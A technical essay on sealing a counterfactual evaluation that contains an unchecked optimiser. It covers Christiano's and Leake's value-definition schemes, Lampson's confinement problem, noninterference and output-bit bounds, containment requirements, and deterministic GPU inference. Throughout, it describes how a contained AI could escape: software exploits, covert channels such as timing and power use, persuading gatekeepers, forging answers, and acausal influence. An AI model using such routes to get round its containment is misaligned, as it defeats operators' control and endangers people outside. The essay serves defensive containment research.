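# Sealing the machine that evaluates a counterfactual with a powerful optimiser: requirements, limits and tests

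## What is being sealed: an optimiser inside a hypothetical question

A counterfactual evaluation works out what would have happened, or what answer someone would have given, in a situation that did not occur. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, use such an evaluation to define an AI's goal. Under these proposals, the AI should do whatever a particular person would have told it to do if that person had been able to think for a very long time with very good tools. One of those tools may be an optimiser, a program that searches for outputs or actions that score highly on some objective, and nobody may know whether that objective is safe. If a real computer works out the hypothetical in full, it also runs the optimiser.

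The obvious precaution is a sealed run, which is one execution of a counterfactual evaluation under all the containment requirements its operators choose. The usual requirements are deterministic execution, an air gap (no wired or wireless connection to any other machine), isolated hardware, encrypted execution (the machine runs a program without learning anything about it), a narrow output that someone audits, a single invocation, and no persistent state (nothing that one run can change and a later run can read). Some of these may bound what an optimiser can do however capable it is, while others only make escape harder. Sorting them requires knowing what is being sealed, which the proposals leave rather open.

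### Defining a goal by what someone would answer

Writing human values down directly is hard, and people disagree about what to write. Indirect normativity, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids this difficulty by specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (Effective Altruism Forum, *Indirect normativity*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). To his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

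In a summary posted for discussion as *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano proposes taking an emulation of a human (a program that reproduces the behaviour of one person's brain), putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The formal version has two parts. H is a mathematical description of the brain, and T is a computer with unlimited time and memory, which could be defined as a Turing machine. H works with T for as long as it likes and then outputs a number, U, which the AI tries to maximise. U can depend on the AI's conduct because H can use T to simulate the AI and see what it does.

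*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Both are exactly defined but very hard to compute. The hope is that an AI could estimate U well enough to act on it.

A reply in the thread under *formalizing value extrapolation* suggests that a person with an unlimited computer would start by building themselves a pleasant place to work, and then a community of colleagues, made from copies of themselves, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. In another exchange there, a reply suggests that the definition could protect H from accidental infinite loops by stopping any computation that would take more than, say, a million years. But the same reply says that H should ultimately be able to run subroutines that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, which excludes a fixed cap on the number of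 steps. Running enormous computations is therefore the purpose of T in this design.

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposes a different hypothetical with the same feature. Her question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, begins with a real event in which someone generates a very large random file on a computer and a person reads it straight away. The file is in fact noise, but if it had looked like a message, the person would have treated it as a question, worked on it for about a week, and saved an answer in an agreed form. The random bits are so unlikely to occur anywhere else that a mathematical definition can use them to find this place and moment among all the worlds that a program could compute.

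Leake and Persson give the definition in full. Its core is a pair of programs, f and g. Applied to a state of the world ω, the program f separates the file b from everything else, τ, and g puts the two together again:

f(ω) = (b, τ)  and  ω′ = g(b′, τ).

Here b′ is another file of the same length as b, so ω′ is a world just like the real one except that the person finds the question b′ in place of the noise. The definition follows ω′ forward in time to find the answer. The answer must carry a signature so that a chance string can't pass for one. This signature is 2^31 bits long, about 270 megabytes, and is computed from the answer and the question together by a function designed to require a lot of computation. Many pairs f and g satisfy the equations, so the definition gives more weight to simple and fast ones and yields a probability-like distribution over answers.

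One week is a short time to settle what an AI should do, so the person may answer with a formula that calls QACI again on a new question. This lets them pass notes to another version of themselves at the start of the same week. Leake imagines large graphs of such calls, with enough redundancy to survive a truck hitting the person in one of them. The final answer is a function that scores possible actions, and the AI looks for an action with a high score. Because the definition evaluates each answer as mathematics, the person can also write a computation into the formula and receive its result in the next question, which Leake describes as access to a mathematical oracle.

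### The question to Leake

The computation in that formula could be a search over a vast space of programs or plans, whose result goes into the next question for a person to read. One reader asked Leake what stops such a large computation from being an optimisation process that tries to "hack its way out" into the real QACI. Leake answered that nothing fundamentally does, and that the user has to be careful what computation they invoke. The reader objected that aiming powerful optimisation safely sounds like a large part of solving alignment, the problem QACI was supposed to help with.

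In reply, Leake offered three policies for the person in the hypothetical. They could avoid expensive computations entirely. They could wait until successive versions of themselves have proved that any such computation they run is safe. Or they could wait until they have built, very slowly and carefully, a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from its makers.

Abstinence would work, but the hypothetical person would lose the tool that made them so much better placed than a real one. Waiting for proofs is attractive if the proofs exist and cover the right property, and someone has to decide what "safe" means in the theorem. The slow route assumes that careful people with enough subjective time can solve alignment by hand, which may be true. All three are rules of conduct for a person who exists only inside the evaluation, where nobody outside can check whether they follow them.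 Someone who has to authorise a real run can hope that the person follows the rules, but would want a seal that holds even if the person does not.

The worry predates QACI. A participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* asked for assurance that the hypothetical computer would not hack its way out through the AI's thinking about it. One problem Leake leaves open is how to make the intervals resistant to someone launching an unaligned superintelligence within them.

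### Executed, simulated, or only reasoned about

"Getting out" means different things depending on how the evaluation happens.

The simplest case is an evaluation that a real machine executes. Neither proposal could run as written, since one refers to an unlimited computer and the other to whole universes. A run that anyone could specify today would be a smaller version, such as a model of one person with a fixed number of questions and a limit on processor time. The optimiser in such a run is an ordinary process on an ordinary host. It uses memory and time and affects the machine's power draw, and the interpreter that executes it may have bugs. Containment can address all of these, and the engineering requirements apply in full. Containment cannot make the answer true or well meant, because a seal acts on the traffic between the run and the world and does not change the reasoning inside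 the run.

Precautions taken inside a simulation are not barriers between the optimiser and the real world. Suppose the machine simulates a whole planet, where a prudent person runs the dangerous search in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. If the optimiser gets out of the room, it is still in the simulation, and the host has only changed some numbers in memory, much as it would have if the lock had never been touched. Similarly, a simulated metal cage stops simulated radio waves, but the real radio emission comes from the host's circuits and depends on what the host is computing. Only the host and the answer that the simulation returns matter to anyone outside, and the requirements apply to the host exactly as they do in the executed case.

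Inner precautions can still affect who writes the answer. If an AI takes over the simulated town, it can also produce the file that the evaluation takes to be the person's reply. Leake discusses how an AI launched in the counterfactual future could fill the world with its own signed answers so that the evaluation finds those. The countermeasure is to accept only matches as close in time as possible after the question, so that the person's answer outweighs anything a later AI forges. This helps against an AI that arrives a year later, but much less against one that the person starts in the same week, which is presumably why the problem of launches within the interval stays on Leake's list.

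In both *formalizing value extrapolation* and QACI, the seal has to work even if the optimiser has correctly guessed that it is in a sealed run. In the thread under *formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter concedes that a person who found themselves with apparently infinite computers would soon realise that they were in a hypothetical situation. In QACI the person would realise this even sooner, because their signal to start answering is a legible message where there should have been noise. A program the person writes can come to know whatever the person knows.

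The remaining possibility is that nobody runs the hypothetical. An outer AI reasons about it instead, as a mathematician might reason about n above without counting primes. Both proposals mainly intend this. According to one reply in the same thread, an AI can follow the utility function that a program would output without running the program, by reasoning about its likely outputs. The definition in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* is "highly uncomputable", and the plan is to approximate it with something like logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not yet proved. The post's reason for optimism is that even a human can make some helpful guesses about what the process would find.

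Here there is no separate machine to seal. Operators can box the outer AI itself, and Leake requires that, apart from its output, it be "strongly boxed" so that it cannot exploit software or hardware vulnerabilities. Leake's reason is that an AI that cares only about the score of its action would, if it could, take over the world for more computing power. But the operators would then be boxing an executed run of a different program, the outer AI. The box would not separate the outer AI from the optimiser it is thinking about, because that thinking happens inside the outer AI.

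The line between reasoning about a program and running it is also not firm. Someone replying to the remark about likely outputs granted that the AI need not run the program in principle, but said that it might in practice, and could then consume whatever resources the computation takes. Another argument in the thread is that reasoning will sometimes fail. In this example, Christiano's definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and begins with a brute-force search for the data. U is the same as before. A human who knows how the definition came about can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI that has only the formula and cannot break the hash cannot reach that conclusion. The defence was that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The critic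 was not persuaded, and wanted to know what questions it would ask when nobody can formalise "torture". I think the hash case is contrived but effective against the assumption that the AI can carry out any reasoning humans can. An outer AI in that position has a motive to run the computation, and anyone relying on its restraint would need a way to tell when it has started.

### Influence that needs no machine

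An outer AI that only reasons about the hypothetical can still go wrong because of what the hypothetical contains. Christiano (2011) described this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before he published his own definition. Formal specifications of a person tend to rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and so define the person as the simplest program that fits their recorded behaviour. That program may describe an entire universe, in which case we would learn nothing about the person in particular. It may also describe a universe in which a far more powerful agent is simulating the person. Such an agent could predict what the person will say, and if it also controls the setting of the experiment, it can determine the result without the person noticing.

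Another hazard is that a modelled agent may realise that others are modelling it to learn from its behaviour, and act so as to steer what they learn. Christiano has in mind an agent that follows timeless decision theory, which means it chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning is computed, including in other people's predictions. Changes to the complexity measure might cure one or another of these hazards, but Christiano saw no ready cure for all of them.

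*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies the same idea to a predictor that weights every possible program by its simplicity. Very short programs can specify lawful universes, and some of those universes produce agents with goals, which then have some influence over the predictions. For QACI, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* treats this as a danger of adversarial ways of locating the answer, and suggests favouring question-answering events that causally precede the AI. This guards against impostors that appear later, but it is less clear that it guards against an agent that simulates the whole history, including the earlier event.

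The outer AI could itself influence the people in Christiano's hypothetical, who know that it will maximise whatever they hand over. If they choose by predicting how it would respond to each candidate definition, its dispositions help determine their choice, even though no signal passes between them. Participants in the thread under *formalizing value extrapolation* call this acausal control, and one of them feared that the AI would use it to obtain a definition that is easy to maximise. On reflection, the same participant thought this was a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity altogether.

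The reply was that the AI has no such control over a program that takes no input from it. One participant described a reverse box problem, in which the hypothetical must keep the AI out. The initial program should take no input, output its result blindly, and avoid running the outer AI for the same reason it should avoid running any other unsafe AI. The objector accepted the last point. But the reply included a qualification that once the people inside are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, since this is how they control it. Another participant distinguished between the AI controlling the final value, which it must do, and controlling the researchers who prepare the definition, which it must not do. Yet another considered this distinction a safety heuristic, which the researchers might relax once they understood enough theory.

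So the reply holds as long as nobody in the hypothetical models the outer AI, but Christiano's design gives them every reason to do so eventually. Leake fixes the scoring program in advance, makes it deterministic and has it ignore all input, so that the AI cannot alter the program's true result. This blocks ordinary interference, but a fixed computation can still contain a prediction of the AI, and its result then depends on what the AI is like.

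*An argument against indirect normativity* raises a different objection and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post withholds the details because of a forum rule, so the objection is hard to weigh. One commenter says that blackmail could let a remote agent take over an AI not designed to resist it, and that this problem extends well beyond indirect normativity. Another points out that the researchers inside the definition could notice any problem the commenters can, and sees a greater risk in the outer AI, which might lose a bargaining game and abandon the evaluation. If either is right, the remedy belongs to decision theory, because there is no physical connection to cut.

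### Through the machine or through the answer

In an executed run, with or without a simulated world in it, the optimiser can affect the outside world through the machine, using a flaw in the interpreter, a fault in the hardware, a radio emission, or the time at which the run stops. Leake lists as an open problem how to box the AI so that its intended output is its only meaningful means of steering the world. Most of the engineering requirements are attempts to solve that problem.

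The optimiser can also affect the outside world through its answer, which the operators want to receive. In Leake's illustration, the answer is a Linux command that a computer then executes, and she expects that command to build and launch a better AI. Perfectly isolating the machine would not limit what the command does. Operators can make the answer smaller, but without an answer they would have no reason to run the machine, and even a yes or no lets the optimiser choose which of two things they do next.

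## Defining a seal, and telling a limit from a delay

Judging a seal requires a written description of what it has to withstand, which security engineers call a threat model. For a sealed run, the threat model lists what the optimiser can do, what it starts with, and what counts as a breach.

### What the optimiser can do and what it knows

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) starts from Bostrom's list of the "cognitive superpowers" an advanced AI might have. An AI that plans and hacks well might escape through a software flaw. If it is also good at technology, it might find a covert channel, which carries information through something not built for messages, such as timing, heat or radio emission. An AI with social skill might persuade someone to help it, and other abilities might give it something to offer or threaten. The three researchers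 want upper and lower bounds on how well an AI of a given intelligence could find each kind of flaw, but they don't have them. For an unchecked optimiser, the cautious assumption is that it is as good as possible at all of this. The only abilities operators can set rather than guess are how many steps it may take and how much memory it may use.

The optimiser's starting knowledge is harder to restrict. Babcock and colleagues observe that developers control everything a contained AI learns from, so hiding information from it is easier than keeping secrets in software already in use. It is uncertain how much this achieves. They cite the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data, and Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who argues that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual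 observation. Little can be hidden in a counterfactual evaluation anyway, because its input includes a model of a person and perhaps of a whole world with books and computers. The threat model should therefore assume that the optimiser understands people, the host and the seal. Cryptographers similarly assume that attackers know how a cipher works, and keep only the key secret.

### Lampson's confinement problem

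Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a more ordinary kind of untrusted program. A customer gives private data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The service may do its job and also pass the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to constrain the service while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. A solution must work for any program, though one that misbehaves may stop working once confined.

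In Lampson's more obvious examples of leaks, the service could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It could also encode information in the bill, which the owner has to see. Even reading a file can leak information on a system that locks files in use, because another program can test whether the file is locked. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running at the same time can detect the resulting changes in speed. Noise slows this last channel down, but Lampson notes that a suitable code will still get the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

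Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A memoryless program that calls no other program is confined, but Lampson considers this total isolation impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the part of the system that manages the machine. He therefore lets a confined program call the supervisor if the customer trusts the supervisor, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. He proposes masking the bill and the covert channels, which means that the caller decides in advance what will appear on them. The supervisor then enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. A customer who finds this too wasteful can accept some leakage and bound the capacity of the covert channels instead.

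A seal that blocks a list of channels depends on the list being complete. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

A sealed run differs from Lampson's case in what it protects, since the optimiser may have no secret to pass on and no owner waiting outside. The danger is that its choice of what to compute can change what people or machines outside do. Babcock and colleagues describe an AI that shapes its power use so that a graph of it carries a message, perhaps to staff who do not realise that a harmless-looking action could release the AI. A breach should therefore include any effect that events inside the seal have on the outside view beyond the permitted answer, whether or not anyone is known to be listening. The outside view is everything about the run that a person or device outside can observe. It has to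 include later observations, since an optimiser that alters the machine's firmware may change nothing visible until the next run.

### From noninterference to k output bits

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer mathematically formalised the strictest version of this requirement, which they called noninterference. According to a summary by SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

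In symbols, suppose that two users, H and L, share a machine. Let α be any sequence of actions by the two of them, and let α∖H be the same sequence with H's actions deleted. Write out(α) for what L sees after the machine has processed α. H does not interfere with L if

out(α) = out(α∖H)  for every α.

L sees exactly what L would have seen if H had never touched the machine. For a sealed run, let x stand for everything inside the seal, including the optimiser's program and data, and let e stand for everything the operators fix from outside, such as the starting time and the step budget. If V(x, e) is the outside view, noninterference requires

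V(x, e) = V(x′, e)  for all x, x′ and e.

Because the equation covers every x, it describes the host and its surroundings and needs no assumption about what the optimiser wants.

The outside view of a sealed run must include timing. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines confidentiality for a program p that receives a secret bit by requiring Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), where Out is the sequence of values the program publishes. Out does not show when the values are published, or whether a silent program has stopped or is still running. A program could therefore meet this definition and still reveal the bit by publishing sooner when the bit is 1.

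Full noninterference would also make the run useless, since the answer is part of the view and could not depend on the computation. A useful run needs a weaker property. If X is the set of everything that could be inside the seal, then for each fixed e,

|{V(x, e) : x ∈ X}| ≤ 2^k.

An outside observer can see at most 2^k distinguishable views of the run. The number of output bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such views, so the run outputs at most k bits. When k = 0, only one view is possible, which is noninterference again.

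The count has to cover the whole view. A run that always returns yes or no has two possible views, or one bit. If it can also fail to finish, it has three, or about 1.6 bits. If it always finishes within an hour and the operators can see in which second, it has 2 × 3,600 = 7,200, or about 12.8 bits, most of them from the timing. The host can remove the excess by releasing the answer only when the hour is over and reporting "no" if the run has failed. This is Lampson's masking, and it restores the one-bit bound if nothing else about the run is visible.

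This k limits how many futures the optimiser can choose between. Let F(v) be what happens in the world after the outside sees v. There are at most 2^k views, so there are at most 2^k such futures, and the optimiser can bring about whichever it prefers if it can predict them. This bound holds however clever the optimiser is, but it doesn't restrict what the futures contain. If a one-bit output opens or closes the floodgates of a dam, one of the two possible futures may be a disaster. A 24-bit output that only sets the colour of a lamp in an empty room allows more than 16 million futures, all harmless. Calculating the harm per output bit therefore requires knowing what people and machines will do in response to the output.

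### The three grades and a test for them

A limit is a bound on leakage or influence that holds however capable the optimiser is. A conditional limit holds as long as a stated assumption about mathematics, hardware or people is true. A delay increases the resources or time needed to get out but sets no bound on leakage or influence.

To grade a measure, the person specifying the run names the assumption it depends on and asks whether more intelligence alone could make that assumption false. This test is only informative if they have good reason to believe the assumption, because otherwise they could class any weak measure as a conditional limit by assuming that it has no flaws.

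Counting gives an example of a limit. If a receiver takes a single reading and records it as 0 or 1, the optimiser can produce at most two different readings, however intelligent it is. This limit applies only to the answer. The claim that nothing else about the run is visible needs to be graded separately.

Encryption gives a conditional limit. Suppose the machine hides the run's contents with a cipher that nobody can break without solving a certain mathematical problem, and that solving the problem takes more steps than any computer could perform. Then no optimiser could break the cipher, however intelligent it was. The limit is conditional because the assumption about the number of steps may already be false, and a powerful optimiser might find a shortcut that people have missed.

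An ordinary virtual machine, software that gives a program a simulated computer to run on, is a delay. It doesn't qualify as a conditional limit because we can't reasonably assume that it has no exploitable flaw. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of vulnerabilities for their 2017 guidelines, they found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. The seal therefore depends on the optimiser not finding one of them, and a more intelligent optimiser is more likely to find one.

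Human behaviour can fall under either grade, depending on the rest of the seal. "The operator will not let it out" is a poor assumption if the optimiser can talk to the operator. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) recounts a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release him even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later replicated the result. But suppose the operator writes down what to do for "yes" and for "no" before the run begins, and sees nothing of the run except that answer. The optimiser then has no way to influence the operator before the decision, so "the operator will follow the written plan" can support a conditional limit.

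### The requirements that others have proposed

The two papers by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy are about containers for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Researchers would use these containers to test an AGI before they know whether it is safe. The 2016 paper lists six requirements for a container, most of which have a counterpart in a sealed run.

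| Requirement for a container | What it demands | Counterpart in a sealed run |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended input or output | No internet access, radio signalling, reading of deleted files, or storage between tests | Air gap, isolated hardware, no persistent state |
| Trustworthy logs and debugging | Programmers see the actual computation, not what the AGI wants to show them | No direct counterpart |
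| Reliable checks | Automatic checks can stop the AGI, which cannot remove them or inspect them in detail | No direct counterpart |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs give the same result, and all randomness comes from an explicit seed | Deterministic execution |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a pristine state after a test | No persistent state |
| Test isolation | Experiments on the same hardware or at the same time cannot signal to one another | Isolated hardware |

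Logs and automatic checks have no counterpart because they serve researchers who want to watch the AGI they are testing, and watching widens the outside view. Every log entry that an operator reads can carry output bits. A check that visibly stops the run adds at least one more view, and a detailed alarm adds many. The 2017 guidelines cover part of this problem, suggesting that intrusion detectors might have to censor the details of what happened. An operator who decides that a check is worth the extra bits still has to count them.

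The 2017 guidelines list encrypted execution, a narrow output and a data centre in a very inaccessible place as examples of heavy containment, which is meant to be containment that people have strong theoretical reason to believe an AI cannot circumvent. By the test above, these examples do not belong together, because encryption can give a conditional limit and a small set of answers can give a limit, but a remote location only makes the machine harder to reach. In the 2016 paper, "light", "medium" and "heavy" described the burden on developers, and a measure can be very burdensome without setting a bound. The 2017 guidelines class stopping an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs as medium containment, while this report treats it as part of having no persistent state. Neither paper lists a single invocation as a requirement.

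In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a different arrangement, an oracle AI that answers questions but does not otherwise act. This is closer to a sealed run than an AGI under test is, and it corresponds mainly to the requirement for a narrow, audited output. The 2017 guidelines cite the paper together with Yampolskiy's work on restricting communication so that even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous. An oracle that answers open-ended questions would not meet that standard, since a long answer leaves plenty of room for persuasion. According to the guidelines, Yampolskiy suggests asking a small number of yes/no questions and securely shuffling the answers before anyone sees them.

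### Whether undecidability rules out a seal

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containment is mathematically impossible. The argument is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop on a particular input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program and input.

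Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always tell whether running a program R on data D would harm humans. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Alfonseca and colleagues call this the undecidability of the harming problem. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and has at least one operation that harms humans, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

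The proof is sound, but it uses "containment" in a particular sense. A machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The second condition matters because a strategy that never ran anything would satisfy the first. A seal instead applies the same restrictions to harmless and harmful programs, and may make many harmless ones useless. The proof itself relies on a kind of seal, because its assumption that running T is harmless rests on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, being isolated from the external world.

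A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER) published a different objection, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that engineers study particular programs and often prove things about them. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That would not help here, because Christiano's hypothetical computer and Leake's formulas are meant to run whatever the person writes.

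CSER's main point does apply to the host. The operators choose the host program and can keep it small enough to verify, even if they know nothing about the optimiser. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach, with a proof that represents the AI only by the action it emits at each step and covers every strategy that such actions can express. The guarantee is a conditional limit because it depends on a machine-checked proof about the surrounding software and on the assumption that events in the model correspond to real effects outside. Radio emission that the model leaves out would be a gap in that correspondence.

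A fixed budget of T steps removes the undecidability, because anyone can find out whether a program performs a forbidden operation by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict says. If the verdict arrives with enough of the budget left for the program to act on it, the verdict is wrong, so a correct checker must use essentially the whole budget. This lower bound applies to the hardest programs, and many ordinary ones are much easier to judge. But checking an unknown optimiser by running it carries the same risks as any other run, so the check must also be sealed.

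Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for AI agents that use tools. When the agent's context, stored values and running time are finite, safety becomes decidable but remains intractable. Their procedure also needs a decidable list of what counts as dangerous. No such list exists when danger is defined by a program's behaviour, because whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable.

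A fixed output alphabet also changes the question. If the run can produce only 2^k answers and the operators have fixed their response to each, there are 2^k cases to consider, and no computability theorem prevents anyone from considering them all. A finite table marking each answer harmless or harmful exists, but Franco and Gershenson point out that the existence of such a table does not mean anyone can work out what is in it. They also extend their impossibility result to a chatbot that leads a human reader to do something dangerous, treating the reader as a machine that executes whatever the text encodes. The comparison is loose for a reader who can receive only "yes" or "no", but it is still difficult to work out which answer is harmful. If the operators ask whether a new drug is safe, "yes" is harmful when the drug is poisonous, and they need evidence about the drug to know that.

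## Making the run deterministic

A sealed run is deterministic if its answer depends only on what the operators wrote down before it started: the program, the input, the number of steps and the amount of memory. The program has no clock, random source, sensor or network to read. If it needs random numbers, it generates them by a fixed rule from a starting value in the recorded input.

Let s₀ be the contents of memory at the start, with the program and input already loaded, and let δ be the rule that turns each state of the machine into the next. After T steps the state is

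s_T = δ^T(s₀),

which means δ applied T times. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the outside world. Two runs that start from the same s₀ pass through the same states, whatever the date and whoever is in the building. The proof is an induction on the number of steps, and it needs no assumption about what the program is trying to do.

Determinism restricts what information gets into the sealed machine, and an optimiser that cannot observe the outside has less to plan with. Unlike noninterference, determinism does not restrict what gets out, so a deterministic program could still leak all the information it holds.

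### A machine with only one possible result

Operators can make the run deterministic by executing the program on an interpreter, a second program that reads and carries out the first one's instructions. If the interpreter has no instruction for reading the time or a device, the optimiser cannot read either. The interpreter should be small, and its specification should give an exact result for every instruction in every case, including division by zero, a sum too large to store, and a read from memory that the program never wrote. Many programming languages leave some of these cases undefined, so the result depends on the host machine and acts as an unrecorded input to the run.

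A time limit in seconds makes the result depend on the host's speed, so the interpreter should count instructions and stop after T instructions. A memory request can also reveal something about the host if it succeeds only when the host has enough memory to spare. If the memory size is declared in advance, the interpreter reserves and clears that memory before the first step, and a request for more fails at the same point in every run.

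Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time, and they race when the result depends on which finishes first. The simplest remedy is to use one thread. If that is too slow, several threads can work on separate parts of the result, as long as the program combines the parts in a fixed order or with an operation that gives the same result in any order, such as adding integers.

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, applies these rules to neural networks. His software, tritify, converts a network's weights to integers once and replaces functions such as the exponential with integer tables. Karim warns that, besides avoiding fractions, the specification must fix the size of the integers, the treatment of overflow and rounding, and the order of operations. A small language model given 512 tokens (word fragments) produced the same cryptographic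 hash on an Apple chip and an AMD chip, which have different instruction sets. Vector instructions and multiple threads cut the computation time from 133.7 to 11.4 seconds without changing the hash.

These are one company's own measurements, from a preprint. The integer network also differs slightly from the original, with a different top-ranked next token at three of the 512 positions, all near-ties. This need not matter for a sealed run if the operators specify the integer version from the start.

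### How other people's requests change an answer

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so additions often have to round. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

The true sum is 1008. In the first line the machine adds the 4s one at a time and rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time, so both are lost. In the second it adds the two 4s together first, which makes them large enough to affect the rounded total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives a more extreme case, in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produced 102 different totals when added in random orders.

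Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks, gives identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The lab adds that computing a language model's next token usually involves no "atomic adds", which let many GPU cores add to one total in whatever order they finish. Both facts count against a common explanation for why language models' outputs vary, which was that threads race.

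The main cause of nondeterminism is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the sums among the cores according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle. The software may therefore split each sum between several cores and then add the parts, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time.

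Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses then diverged further, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If a sealed run used a shared server, other users' activity could affect its answer.

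The lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs for one operation, and these kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving one kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

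LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source model server, built on these kernels. They reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Other workloads slow down more. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the server put the whole batch through the slower kernels. For matrix multiplication alone, *CoRun* (2026) reports slowdowns of up to 36.2 times.

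Operators of a sealed run can avoid much of this overhead because they have no other users to serve. They can fix the batch size and the shape of every computation, as *BlockLock* (2026) does with ordinary kernels. The method in *LLM-42* is less suitable because its running time still varies with the load. It generates tokens quickly in changing batches, recomputes them in a fixed shape, and discards any that differ. The released tokens are deterministic, but the load affects how much work is discarded and therefore how long the run takes.

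A "deterministic" setting is also weak evidence that a system is deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four deterministic configurations of two production servers. Three passed every test on one Llama model, but all four failed in every category on a Gemma model. In one test, which compared reading a text all at once with generating it token by token, the four configurations gave identical results in 3 to 192 of 384 comparisons. Qin and colleagues do not regard all such mismatches as bugs, because the developers had mostly tried to remove only the effects of batch size.

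Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a machine-checked proof covers its scheduling and memory management. The proof takes about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of engine code, which is a good reason to use a small interpreter. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Their definition of determinism does not require a request ever to finish, so a sealed run would also need the fixed step count.

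### Getting different chips to agree

Even with a fixed batch, two GPU models may produce different results when neither is faulty. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the version or number of GPUs can significantly alter a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, find differences between GPU models within a single matrix instruction. One reason is that successive NVIDIA chips keep different amounts of precision while adding: 24 bits on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100, according to experiments cited in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026).

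GPU manufacturers do not fully document this arithmetic. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally models three GPU generations and reports subtle disagreements with earlier studies of the same hardware. So anyone who wants a GPU's exact semantics may have to reconstruct them by experiment.

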